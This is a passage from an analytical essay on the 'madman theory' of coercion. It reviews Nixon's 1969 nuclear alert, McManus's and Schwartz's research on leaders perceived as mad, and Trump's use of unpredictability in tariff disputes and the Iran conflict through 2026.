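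Nixon also failed to get what he wanted. The Soviets did not change their policy on Vietnam, and the North Vietnamese did not change their position in Paris. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, published when the documents appeared in 2002, raised the possibility that Nixon had overestimated Soviet influence in Hanoi. If so, even a frightened Soviet government might have been unable to deliver the concession, so his failure to win it does not by itself show that Moscow thought he was sane.

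Nixon kept making nuclear threats in later crises, including the civil war in Jordan and the war between India and Pakistan. A Soviet foreign minister complained that Nixon ordered so many alerts that it was "hard to know" what each one meant. According to an essay published by History News Network, this suggests that the madman theory worked to a degree in Moscow. It could equally mean that the Soviets had begun to pay less attention to the alerts because there were so many.

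### Was the alert about China?

Historians also disagree about whom Nixon was trying to influence. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China were fighting over their border, and American intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Nixon might have ordered the alert to deter them. State Department historians, who had full access to the classified record, found "no definitive explanation" for the alert. They gave deterring the Soviets as one of two main possibilities, the other being that the alert was related to Vietnam. Kissinger's memoirs never mention the alert directly, but the Federation of American Scientists points to a line where he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against the Chinese facilities.

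More of the contemporary evidence points to Vietnam. On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. Kissinger had asked the Pentagon to show that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality "on or about 1 November", the deadline he and Nixon had given Hanoi. Haig wanted the measures finished early enough for Nixon to learn whether they had worked before his 3 November speech on Vietnam. A plan to protect China would not have needed either date or the pursuit of ships bound for Haiphong. Kissinger also told Suri that the maneuvers were meant to back up American threats and press the Soviets to help in Vietnam.

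Nixon may still have welcomed any effect the alert had on the Sino-Soviet border dispute. But if historians with the secret files cannot be sure what the alert was for, Soviet officers watching from outside had little chance of connecting it to the Vietnam peace talks. China's forces also went on alert in the same period, and the CIA could not tell whether they were reacting to the Americans, the Soviets or neither.

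### Beyond one case

The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann use Nixon's 1969 attempt as an example of a wider failure of nuclear threats. They studied 19 crises in which a state used such threats to try to force concessions from another. In almost all of them, leaders voiced little worry about losing control and stumbling into war. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the illusion of control, a tendency to overestimate one's power over events that is especially strong in people with authority. Across more than 200 attempts at military coercion in the twentieth century, they also found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded slightly less often than states without them.

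These findings count mainly against Schelling's idea of a shared risk of accident, which Sechser and Fuhrmann treat together with the madman theory. Their comparison of success rates did not separate leaders who seemed mad from leaders who seemed sane. It also can't show how nuclear states would have fared without their weapons, since those states may have made more ambitious demands. Their only evidence on madness itself is the case of Nixon, who tried to frighten the Soviet government but also took care not to alarm it, his allies or the American public.

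## What statistical studies and experiments have found

Roseanne McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?*, published online by the *British Journal of Political Science* in December 2019, was the first large study to test the madman theory directly by comparing leaders who seemed mad with leaders who seemed sane across many disputes. It found that seeming mad mostly hurt a leader. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) used survey experiments and found that seeming mad helped a leader a little against foreign opponents but hurt the leader considerably at home.

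### Counting the word "crazy"

McManus counted how often news reports from 1986 to 2010 called each leader "crazy", "insane" or "irrational". She assumed that officials and the informed public tend to form similar opinions of foreign leaders. As in her case studies, she did not try to assess any leader's mental health. A list of reckless acts would not have worked either, because a threat that looks insane in one dispute may be shrewd in another.

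Each leader gets a score for each year, and most scores are zero. McManus labeled the top 15 percent of the non-zero scores "strong" and the rest "slight", because scores climb steeply from about that cutoff.

Most of the leaders near the top of the list are unsurprising. Saddam Hussein and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe have the highest totals, and each had a strong reputation for madness in six different years. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran, Kim Jong Il of North Korea and Muammar al-Qaddafi also rank high. Some leaders of democracies, including George W. Bush, Tony Blair and John Howard of Australia, had slight reputations for madness for much of their time in office.

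The highest score for any single year belongs to Abdalá Bucaram, who was president of Ecuador for six months in 1996 and 1997. Ecuadorians called him "El Loco", and their Congress removed him for mental incapacity. Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, who publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS, reached the strong category in one year. Few foreign governments can have feared an attack by either man. McManus defines perceived madness as a departure from normal preferences or decision-making that makes a leader more likely to use force, but a count of adjectives also picks up leaders who seem eccentric in ways that don't threaten other countries. Including them probably makes a reputation for madness look less important than it is.

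In LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, McManus and colleagues also found little support for the theory, using an earlier version of the data that covered 1986 to 2005 and used five adjectives. The two versions share most of their years, so this is only weak confirmation, but it suggests that the result does not depend on the exact choice of adjectives.

### Who gets attacked

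McManus first tested general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges over the long run. She had 62,384 observations of whether another state had targeted a leader's country in a dispute involving the threat or use of force. If opponents are afraid to provoke a madman, they should challenge such leaders less often than other leaders.

They challenged them much more often. Leaders with strong reputations for madness were nearly six times as likely to be targets as leaders with none, and leaders with slight reputations were 1.4 times as likely. Such disputes are rare, so even a sixfold increase can leave the yearly risk low. If a leader with no such reputation ran a 0.5 percent risk of a challenge from a particular rival in a given year, a slight reputation would raise the risk to 0.7 percent and a strong one to almost 3 percent. (The 0.5 percent is an invented starting point.)

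The result contradicts one of the benefits that Campbell-Seremetis finds in Schelling's argument. If threats do not work on a leader who cannot weigh costs, opponents should have little reason to threaten that leader. McManus attributes the difference to the commitment problem, because opponents who doubt that a leader will ever keep the peace have less to lose by starting a fight. Her data record who challenged whom but not why, so this explanation rests partly on her theory and case studies.

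### What happens once a dispute has begun

To study crisis bargaining, McManus examined whether the target responded militarily in 759 cases where the leader's own country had issued the challenge. A strong reputation for madness raised the chance of a military response by about 40 percent. This estimate depends more on how she set up the analysis than the deterrence estimate does.

A slight reputation for madness made leaders more successful when their country held at least about half of the two states' combined military capabilities. For example, the leader of a country with twice its rival's capabilities (a two-thirds share) might benefit, but the rival's leader (with a one-third share) would not.

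A reputation for madness affects how likely B thinks an attack is, but not how destructive it would be. In the earlier notation, B complies when pD is greater than C. If B would lose at most 15 from an attack and 20 from complying, it should refuse even when it is certain that A will attack. A powerful state can make D large enough for its leader's reputation to matter.

This is the most encouraging result for the madman theory in McManus's data, but it calls for caution. She tested several conditions under which madness might help, and the more conditions a researcher tests, the more likely one of them will appear to matter by chance. Dividing the 759 crises by strength of reputation and balance of power also leaves much smaller samples. And hardly any leader of a major power had a strong reputation for madness between 1986 and 2010, so the data cannot show whether such a reputation would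 help or hurt a superpower's leader.

### Whether the reputation causes the attacks

Leaders who start disputes get called crazy in newspapers, and their aggression, rather than their reputation, might be what provokes attacks on them. McManus found that leaders who had recently started disputes did tend to have stronger reputations for madness, as did leaders who had been in office longer. She therefore controlled for the disputes that a leader had started in the previous five years, in effect comparing leaders with similar records of aggression but different reputations.

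That adjustment accounts for past aggression but not for attacks an opponent is already planning. In 2002, newspapers reported President Bush and his officials calling Saddam a madman as they made the case for war with Iraq. Saddam's reputation for madness comes before the invasion in the data and appears to have helped cause it, although the plan to invade was also adding to that reputation.

A related problem is that much of the international press is Western, and Western reporters may be quicker to call a leader crazy if that leader defies the United States. The press does call leaders crazy more often if Washington has labeled their governments "rogue states." McManus accounted for how closely each country voted with the United States at the United Nations and repeated the analysis without American news sources. But British or French newspapers may still quote American officials, so excluding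 American sources removes only part of the bias.

Campbell-Seremetis objects that McManus's measure cannot separate what the media say from what decision-makers believe. A count of adjectives would include Reagan's "mad dog" insult as evidence of how Americans saw Qaddafi, but leave out the signs that Reagan thought Qaddafi could respond to incentives.

The 62,384 observations are also less varied than they might seem, because each leader appears many times, paired with different countries in different years. Four leaders (Saddam, Mugabe, Kim and Ahmadinejad) account for more than half of the years in the strong category. Saddam had wars or armed clashes with several countries for reasons that included oil, borders and debt. A few such leaders can greatly affect the average.

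These objections weaken McManus's estimate but don't reverse it. If a strong reputation for madness had no effect on attacks, some factor she didn't measure would have to make them about six times as likely and be largely confined to leaders the press called crazy. The factor would have to be even more powerful if such a reputation protected leaders. Press bias and planned wars might explain a good part of the sixfold difference, but they seem unlikely to hide a large deterrent benefit. A modest bias could explain all of the 1.4-fold difference for slight reputations.

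### Pacts and sanctions

Researchers have since used McManus's scores to study nonaggression pacts, in which governments promise not to use force against each other. Between 1986 and 2010, the estimated chance that two states would sign such a pact in a given year was 0.23 percent when neither leader had a reputation for madness. It was 0.29 percent when one leader had a slight reputation for madness, and 1.02 percent when one had a strong reputation. The effect was largest between close neighbors, and it shrank when the other state had more allies to protect it.

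One interpretation is that governments near a frightening leader want a written promise of peace. The leader may want the pact too, because it suggests that the frightening behavior has limits. Saudi Arabia signed a nonaggression pact with Saddam in 1989, and the next year he invaded Kuwait, which borders both countries. The Saudis may have signed without trusting him, since even an unreliable promise can help a government gain time.

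Fear may also explain fewer of the pacts than it seems to. Leaders with strong reputations for madness were also more likely to sign defense treaties and agreements to consult in a crisis, which suggests that some of them wanted partners of any kind. But the result held for pacts that contained no promise of military help, so a general desire for treaties does not fully explain it.

Leaders with reputations for madness may be harder to coerce. *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions* (Li, 2025) examined sanctions that the United States, the United Nations and the European Union had imposed since 1989. Li argues that these leaders are less likely to comply, partly because they want to keep their reputations, and that sanctions against them are therefore ineffective.

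If Li is right, seeming mad has a defensive benefit that McManus's test of deterrence does not measure. More states may challenge the leader, but fewer of them may get what they want. Seeming mad may also do the leader more harm over time, because keeping up the reputation means refusing some deals worth accepting. Comparing sanctions cases has a weakness, however. Governments may impose sanctions on such leaders only when milder pressure has already failed, and any leader would be least likely to give in in those disputes.

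### Experiments on voters and legislators

A survey experiment avoids many of these problems. Participants all read about the same imaginary dispute, except for one detail. For example, a researcher might randomly assign half of them to read that the foreign leader making a threat is calm and calculating, and half to read that the leader is erratic. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike on average, so if more people in the second group expect the leader to attack, the description is probably the reason.

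Schwartz ran five such experiments. He found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, and concluded that the madman theory has clearer support than most earlier research had suggested. McManus has also used surveys and survey experiments. In a later talk, also titled *Crazy like a Fox?*, she said that perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible. She and Schwartz agree that seeming mad can make a threat more believable. They differ mainly over how much the target's doubts about what will happen if it complies reduce that advantage.

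Campbell-Seremetis, who thinks seeming irrational invites coercion, also ran experiments for his dissertation. He asked members of the public how they would want their government to deal with a foreign leader, first in a hypothetical dispute and then in the nuclear crisis between the United States and North Korea. In two further surveys, he studied how people come to see a leader as irrational, in one case by showing them pairs of invented leader profiles. He argues that leaders who seem mad also do worse in negotiations.

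His question differs from the one that matters most to the madman theory. A person who thinks a foreign leader is irrational may want their own government to get tougher with that leader, but still want it to give in when the leader threatens a war over something minor. The first preference makes challenges more likely, and the second makes concessions more likely once the leader has issued a threat.

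Most survey participants have never had to decide how to answer a threat of war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that the public influences foreign policy only indirectly, and they included British members of Parliament in their experiments. They tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a computer, rather than a person, will carry it out. This question is related to the madman theory because a computer that launches missiles automatically does not take the consequences into account unless it is programmed to. In that respect, it resembles a leader who is indifferent to the consequences of war.

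Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries, including Britain, not to take certain military steps to help. Some read an ambiguous warning, while others read an explicit nuclear threat that either people or an automated system would carry out. The legislators and two samples of the British public all found the explicit threats more believable than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. Automation made explicit threats somewhat more believable or more effective in all three studies, although Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

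The automated threat also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous warning, it made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and become less willing to give up nuclear weapons. They also thought that automation made an accidental nuclear launch more likely, but the legislators did not. This difference matters for other survey experiments too, because it shows that voters and politicians can have different worries about the same threat.

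These experiments support the idea that a threat is more credible when fear of the consequences will not stop it from being carried out. They are weaker evidence about mad leaders, who may be less predictable than a machine. If the Russian system is set to fire only when NATO crosses a line, NATO is safe, barring accidents, if it does not cross it. An erratic leader might attack anyway, or draw a new line the next week. The automated system is therefore more like McManus's leader who is obsessed with a single issue than one who might do anything.

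### The price at home

Schwartz's other main finding is that seeming mad significantly hurts a leader politically at home. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, an essay that draws on his surveys of the American public, attributes this to voters' desire for competence. Voters who think their leader is or might be crazy are likely to disapprove of that leader, even if the foreign policy has some chance of success. Nixon seems to have understood this. In a private conversation in 1973, he predicted that no madman would ever hold the presidency for long, because the American system throws such people out.

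Disapproval can weaken the threat, because foreign governments follow American politics and may doubt that an unpopular president can carry out a costly policy or keep it going. In the earlier invented example, B stopped its training run when it thought A's leader was 25 percent likely to be mad, because it expected to lose 24 by carrying on and only 20 by stopping. If B still thought the leader was equally likely to be mad but expected opposition at home to prevent one strike in five, its expected loss from carrying on would fall to 19.2, and it would no longer have a reason to stop.

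The essay illustrates this with Trump's tariffs in the spring of 2025. Voters and businesses reacted badly, and Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before any country had signed a deal. Other governments could infer that pressure at home would make him back down again, and perhaps that he was less crazy than he wanted them to think. But the example does not show how much of the reaction at home was due to his seeming mad, because tariffs raise prices, and voters would probably have objected to that under a president everyone considered sane. Schwartz's experiments are better evidence on this point because they can vary a leader's apparent sanity while keeping the policy the same.

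How much political damage a leader suffers at home depends on what the leader has threatened to do. Tariffs have to stay in place for months to hurt the other side, which gives opponents at home time to organize. A president can order an air strike in an afternoon, and voters learn about it afterwards. Elections also matter less to a leader who cannot run again, and hardly at all to a dictator. Schwartz's findings therefore apply most to elected leaders who threaten something slow and expensive.

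A leader can try to avoid losing support at home by looking mad only to foreigners, as Nixon did when he sent private messages to Moscow and Hanoi. This approach depends on secrecy and rules out most of the public behavior that could make the act convincing. A leader who performs in public reaches foreign governments more easily, but voters see the performance too. Some of the leader's own supporters may see the act as cunning, in which case the loss of support will be smaller than the average.

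Schwartz's surveys of Americans can show that voters dislike a leader who seems mad, but not that a foreign government will notice their disapproval and discount the leader's threat. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, observe that few researchers have asked how people in other countries judge American politics. Their own experiment in several countries tests how features of American policymaking, such as the party in power, affect the credibility of US nuclear commitments. A threat has to change the opinion of foreign officials, who would be harder to survey.

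### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

McManus's statistics suggest that a strong reputation for madness is dangerous, while Schwartz's experiments suggest that perceived madness is mildly useful abroad. The findings differ partly because they measure different things. McManus's clearest result is about how often other states start conflicts with a leader. In an experiment on coercion, the conflict has already begun and the respondent only decides how to answer one threat. A reputation for madness could easily make that threat more effective and also, over several years, give more states a reason to attack.

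The two methods also handle demands differently. A leader who expects to frighten people may ask for more, and targets resist large demands more than small ones. The invented figures below show how this could affect the statistics. In them, a reputation for madness reduces resistance to every demand by ten percentage points, but leaders with that reputation mostly make major demands.

| Leader's reputation | Share of demands that are minor | Targets resist minor demands | Targets resist major demands | Targets resist overall |
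|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 80% | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Mad | 20% | 20% | 60% | 52% |

In this example a reputation for madness helps in every dispute, but the leaders who have it meet resistance about 37 percent more often than the others. McManus estimated about 40 percent for strong reputations. Researchers can correct for the size of demands only as far as they can measure what was at stake in each dispute, which is difficult for a sample of hundreds. An experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same demand. But if seeming mad leads real leaders to overreach, the extra resistance is a drawback of the strategy that the experiment doesn't measure.

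Some successes would also be missing from McManus's data. If a target gives in to a quiet hint, there may be no public threat, troop movement or dispute to record. A leader's reputation might therefore show up in the data only when it failed, which could bias the crisis results against the theory. The missing cases do much less to explain the deterrence results, because leaders with strong reputations for madness had more attackers, and the theory predicts they should have had fewer.

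Differences in the strength of the reputation also explain some of the disagreement. McManus's strong category contains leaders whom newspapers around the world had repeatedly called crazy. Someone who reads a few sentences about an imaginary leader has much less evidence and may only mildly suspect that the leader is mad. If so, the limited advantages Schwartz found fit fairly well with McManus's finding that slight reputations help the leaders of powerful states, and with the argument in her later talk that doubts about a leader's promises become most serious when the reputation is very strong.

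An imaginary scenario can show whether a description of a leader changes what people expect and say they would do, but it is a poor guide to how large the change would be in a real crisis, when officials have intelligence reports, military advice and a great deal to lose. Readers may also infer things the researcher did not intend. Someone told that a foreign leader is irrational may picture a poor dictatorship with a small army, so their answer will partly reflect their beliefs about dictatorships. Careful researchers limit this by specifying the country's government and armed forces, but they cannot control everything readers imagine.

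An experiment also skips the step Nixon found hardest, persuading an adversary that he was irrational. A researcher with no reason to lie tells respondents that a leader seems irrational, whereas in 1969 Dobrynin had to rely on Kissinger, who wanted a concession from him.

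## Trump's unpredictability in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump has advertised his unpredictability to everyone, whereas Nixon tried to seem unbalanced to Moscow but steady to Americans. In his first campaign for president, Trump said, "We must as a nation be more unpredictable." In 2017 he wanted his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to warn South Korean negotiators that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". South Korea renegotiated its trade agreement, though the changes were minor. Trump's economic adviser, Gary Cohn, reportedly took the letter that would have ended the agreement off Trump's desk. According to Schwartz's essay in Responsible Statecraft, Trump has had more compliant advisers in his second term and has been freer to carry out his threats.

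James Boys, a researcher at University College London, wrote *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory*, which The National (2026) describes as fitting Trump into an American tradition that began in the first years of the atomic age. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), Boys says Nixon used the strategy "selectively and in secret", while Trump uses it "openly and regularly".

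### When everyone knows the strategy

Shortly before Trump returned to office, Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, predicted in *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* that the strategy would fail. He thought that foreign leaders had learned Trump's methods during his first term, and that a leader who talks about acting mad gives the act away. Soviet officials had watched Nixon for decades, and one remarked that he "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly". Drezner also warned that a president who could not convince anyone he was mad could prove it only by carrying out his most outlandish threats.

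Talking about the strategy may do less damage than Drezner suggests. A sane leader and a mad one could both boast of being unpredictable, so B learns little from the boast. B can learn much more from what happened to governments that refused earlier demands.

Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations counted 22 occasions up to early 2025 on which Trump had threatened foreign adversaries with force, and he had used it on only two of them, or 9 percent. But adversaries may have given in on some of those occasions, leaving Trump no need to carry out the threat. If they gave in on eight (an invented number), he attacked on two of the 14 occasions when they refused, or 14 percent. In the earlier example, B stopped its training run if it put the chance of a strike above 20 percent, so it would carry on if it judged Trump by this record. Two more attacks on governments that refused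 would make it four out of 16, or 25 percent, and B would stop. A leader who usually backs down can therefore recover credibility quickly by attacking once or twice.

An average is a poor guide if B can identify why the leader backs down. In May 2025 Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* journalist, coined the phrase "Trump Always Chickens Out", soon shortened to TACO. His argument was narrower than the slogan, as he thought the administration could not tolerate much pressure from markets and the economy, and would retreat when its tariffs caused pain. If he was right, a target that can hurt Americans should expect Trump to back down, while other targets should take him more seriously.

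### Tariffs on China and Europe

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on goods from almost every country and invited governments to offer better terms. Several did so at once. Schwartz reports that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower their trade barriers if Trump removed the tariffs, and that Britain soon made a deal with real but limited concessions.

China retaliated, and the American tariff on Chinese goods rose to 145 percent. In May the United States agreed to cut it temporarily to 30 percent, before receiving any specific, substantive concession. Schwartz quotes a *New York Times* article that said the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had learned that his adversary "has a pain point". Armstrong's theory would predict this outcome.

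The European Union is a better example for Trump's supporters. He threatened a 50 percent tariff on its goods, then delayed it until July. European officials had earlier refused to accept even 10 percent, but in July they agreed to 15 percent on most of their exports and promised to drop their own tariffs on American industrial goods. They also repeatedly postponed the retaliation they had prepared. Lionel Laurent of Bloomberg wrote, "Maybe it isn't Trump who always chickens out." When traders mocked the president again in 2026, Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that people like them had also thought he would never renegotiate bad trade deals.

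Trump's patchy record of carrying out threats may have been good enough for this demand. Suppose the Europeans expected a tariff of 50 percent if he carried out the threat and 10 percent if he backed down. If p is the chance that he would carry it out, refusing meant an expected tariff of 10 + 40p percent, which is worse than a certain 15 percent whenever p is above 0.125. Leaving aside the other concessions and the damage of a trade war, a leader who carries out one threat in seven could win this deal but could not make B stop its training run in the earlier example.

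European governments also had reason to give way because they feared that Trump would withdraw American military protection and support for Ukraine. Any president willing to use their dependence on the United States would have had great leverage over them, whatever his state of mind.

The Europeans made concessions in return for a lower tariff, and most of their exports still face the 15 percent rate. Across all countries, the average American tariff rose from 2.5 percent in January 2025 to an estimated 27 percent in April. By July 2026, after many negotiations and a Supreme Court decision against some of the tariffs, it was 12.1 percent. Trump had retreated a long way from his highest figures, but the average tariff was still nearly five times what he inherited, so a government that treated the whole program as a bluff would have been wrong.

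### Canada leaves the talks

Boys credits the madman theory with several results from Trump's first term, including higher defense spending by NATO allies and the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA. But Trump made new demands of Canada in 2026 even though it had signed that agreement, which complicates Boys's argument.

Thomas Zeitzoff, who built the model of tough bargainers with Little, writes in *It's a Mad World* (2026) that American negotiators demanded extraordinary concessions from Canada on subjects ranging from the trucking industry to the status of the French language. Trump had also repeatedly belittled Canada and called for annexing it. Canada walked out of the talks in late August, and on 22 August its prime minister, Mark Carney, announced retaliatory tariffs. Asked why he sounded as if he were going to war, Carney answered, "You're at war when you get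 attacked", referring to American tariffs of 50 percent. Within a week, Trump had announced an order renaming Lake Ontario "Lake America".

Canada's economy is far smaller than the United States', and Zeitzoff expects Canada to suffer for walking out. Trump had already imposed tariffs, so Carney had no reason to think he was bluffing, but concessions seemed unlikely to satisfy a president who had signed one trade agreement with Canada, reopened the dispute, and talked of absorbing the country. McManus's account of dispositional madness predicts this kind of refusal. Canadian politics offers a simpler explanation. After the talk of annexation, any prime minister who gave in would have looked weak to voters, so Trump's insults may have made conceding more politically damaging without changing what Carney expected him to do next.

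### Iran from June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear facilities, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. Boys lists this among the threats that Trump carried out after others had assumed he was bluffing. In January 2026 Trump threatened to intervene against Iran's leaders as they violently suppressed protests. When no attack followed promptly, commentators revived the TACO joke. On 28 February, while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing Iran's nuclear program, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes and killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader.

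Scribner (2026), in *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*, writes that Trump expected the campaign against Iran to last four to five weeks. His stated aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and end its support for armed groups abroad. Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026) describes the attack as a bet that overwhelming force would make the Iranian government comply. Iran instead fired missiles and drones at American allies and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil and gas had passed. Trump then had to compel Iran to reopen a strait that had been open before the war.

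Rockbridge Report (2026) reported that on 21 March Trump gave Iran an ultimatum to open the strait completely within 48 hours. The table shows how the dispute developed after that.

| 2026 | Trump's demand or threat | What the United States did | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Open the strait within 48 hours | Put off the threatened strikes | Kept the strait closed |
| 7 April | Accept terms that evening or lose every bridge and power plant | Suspended the strikes shortly before the deadline | Agreed to a two-week ceasefire and kept control of the strait |
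| 13 April | Accept American terms after talks failed in Islamabad | Blockaded Iranian ports | Kept up its own blockade |
| 17 June | Reopen the strait and negotiate over the nuclear program | Signed a 14-point memorandum and lifted the blockade | Signed the memorandum |
| 8 July | Trump calls the agreement "over" | Resumed strikes and, on 14 July, the blockade | Attacked commercial ships |
| 19 August | The "most crushing economic operation" against any country | Tightened the economic pressure | Continued attacks on shipping |

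The events of 7 April come closest to a pure test of the madman theory. Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's civilization, and the journalist Garrett Graff put the chance that he would use a nuclear weapon against Iran at about 3 percent. Trump's defenders thought the threat had worked. Alexander Gray, an official in Trump's first administration, called it "escalating to de-escalate" in The Express Tribune's *Trump's abrupt Iran reversal exposes limits of his leverage*. Jonathan Panikoff, a former American intelligence officer, said Trump had taken Iran to the edge and found at least a temporary way out. David Sanger of *The New York Times* called the ceasefire a tactical victory that settled none of the issues behind the war.

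Drezner, in *The Beclowning of the Madman Theory*, asks what the victory was supposed to be. He writes that the United States had gained only a ceasefire and that Iran still controlled the strait. Oil executives were complaining to the White House about paying Iranian tolls there, which they had not paid before the war. Drezner also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who could not tell whether Iran or Trump had backed down.

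Silver's uncertainty is reasonable, because in either case the bombing stops and both governments claim victory. The terms are some evidence of which case this was. Two days before the deadline, Trump dismissed Iran's ten-point peace plan as "not good enough", but when he suspended the strikes he called it a "workable" basis for talks. The threat was meant to open the strait, and the strait did not stay open. Drezner therefore has the stronger argument about what Trump won, but he cannot show that Iran would have agreed to a ceasefire that week without the threat.

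Silver also worried about repeating such confrontations. A leader could gain something each time and still run a large cumulative risk. If each confrontation carried an independent 3 percent risk of nuclear use, ten would carry a risk of about 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

The June memorandum came closer to what Trump wanted. It provided for an immediate end to the fighting, an open strait, and 60 days of negotiations on a final nuclear agreement. But it followed two months of blockade, so economic damage may have contributed more to it than frightening language did. The memorandum lasted three weeks. On 8 July Trump said he did not want to deal with the Iranians any more. Two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026), he agreed to further talks but insisted that the ceasefire was over. Iran's chief negotiator said his country was ready for "all-out defence" if the United States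 betrayed the interim agreement.

By then Trump's reassuring statements had become as hard to interpret as his threats. CNN counted at least 38 times between March and 9 June when he wrongly said a deal was close. Iran's leaders also had to consider that the war had started during negotiations. They kept refusing Trump's main demands even after the bombing of June 2025 and the killing of Khamenei, which suggests that their main doubt was not whether the United States would use force. They may have expected more attacks whatever they signed, or valued the nuclear program and the strait more than anything Trump could still destroy.

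In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told other foreign ministers that Trump had considered resuming the war or making a deal, but had chosen to keep squeezing Iran's economy. Croucher (2026), in *Trump says no Iran deal*, quotes Rubio's prediction that economic realities would eventually "penetrate the skull of the most radical lunatic". A leader does not need a reputation for madness to make a blockade credible once it is in force, because the target is already suffering the harm. Rubio was counting on Iran's leaders to weigh that harm sensibly, and Schelling thought a coercer must count on its target to do so.

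Iran had not yielded by early December. Observers counted at least 37 attacks on ships in and near the strait in October, the highest monthly figure of the war. Rafael Grossi, who heads the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had seen no rebuilding at the bombed sites. But he could not verify what had happened to some 441 kilograms of uranium, enriched to as much as 60 percent, that Iran had held before June 2025. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader, said that reviewing whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an "unavoidable necessity". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump pushes Iran strikes decision to new year* reports that Trump then put off deciding on new strikes. *Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran* (Charles, 2026) reports that on 4 December he gave up pursuing a deal and kept the blockade.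 Croucher had warned a few weeks earlier that such declarations rarely last.

The war also hurt Trump politically at home. His party lost control of Congress in November, and Vice President JD Vance said "the reason we lost is the war". The Cato Institute's *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* argues that Iran's leaders probably knew how little Americans wanted another ground war in the Middle East, and so took the threats less seriously. That fits Schwartz's argument about domestic opposition, although voters in 2026 were also reacting to fuel prices.

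David Frum, whom Drezner also quotes, thinks Trump has shown "every quality of the madman except indifference to pain". Yet Trump attacked Iran twice in nine months. Armstrong's narrower theory can explain both the attacks and the aversion to pain, because Trump expected a short war and became eager for a way out when oil prices rose. Iran and China both had some way to hurt Americans, and both held out. If other governments learn from them, they will answer the next threat by looking for a way to hurt Trump's voters, and the dispute will be longer and more damaging even if he backs down.

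### Strategy, temperament or power

These episodes are limited evidence about the madman theory because no one can be sure that Trump was following it. Boys says that only Trump knows how far he is doing so deliberately, but that foreign governments repeatedly mistook "deeply held policy stances", such as his decades-old belief in tariffs, for bluffs. A leader who acts on such long-held views has extreme preferences, in McManus's terms, rather than feigning irrationality. A target that offers him concessions to avoid a tariff may find that he prefers the tariff to the concessions.

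Zeitzoff addresses a related puzzle that the political scientists Elizabeth Saunders and Mark Copelovitch had been discussing. Rational-choice theories of foreign policy assume that leaders mainly want money and power. A leader might start a conflict because victory would be popular, because low approval ratings make a gamble worthwhile, or to seize a valuable resource. None of these motives easily explains why Trump would start a trade war with a friendly neighbor while fighting Iran and facing high inflation.

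Zeitzoff thinks Trump's behavior reveals a measurement problem in theories that treat leaders as rational, but doesn't refute them. Leaders care about status, grievances and their place in history as well as money and office, but scholars' models tend to leave out the first three because their value is harder to estimate. He may be right, and a government that knew what Trump resented could probably predict him better than one that assumed he only wanted votes. But this defense makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can make any decision look rational by adding a new desire after the event.

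Boys is less confident about the strategy's future than its past. He expects Trump to become more predictable as his term runs out, which makes it more likely that someone will call his bluff. He also accepts that a threat, if believed, could lead an opponent to strike first or to see no point in negotiating with a madman.

Even when Trump's threats succeed, the reason may be American power rather than his unpredictability. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work* compares bargaining to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other until one swerves. The driver of the larger car has the advantage because a crash would do more damage to the other car. The United States has the larger car in nearly every dispute, so European concessions are weak evidence that Trump seemed insane.

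No one knows what a calmer president would have obtained, and the answer probably differs from case to case. In Europe, a calmer president with the same leverage might have won as much, but might also never have threatened allies with 50 percent tariffs. With Iran, the 2015 nuclear deal offers a precedent, since the Obama administration reached it without a war. But Iran had not yet seen an American president abandon that deal, and had not yet lost a supreme leader to an American and Israeli attack.

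The effects on allies are also hard to assess. In January 2026 Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, and to impose tariffs on NATO members that opposed him, then reversed himself. Sam Menassa, a columnist who believes that unpredictability has often helped Trump in negotiations, writes in Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Politics of Uncertainty* (2026) that America's allies can no longer anticipate its next move either. When Rubio asked the other members of the Group of Seven in November to help protect shipping near Iran, none committed to do so. They may have distrusted Trump, or they may simply have wanted no part in the war.

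## How a leader's persona gets misread

A foreign government that cannot predict a leader still has to decide which threats to take seriously. It may dismiss a sincere threat as theater or believe one made only for show.

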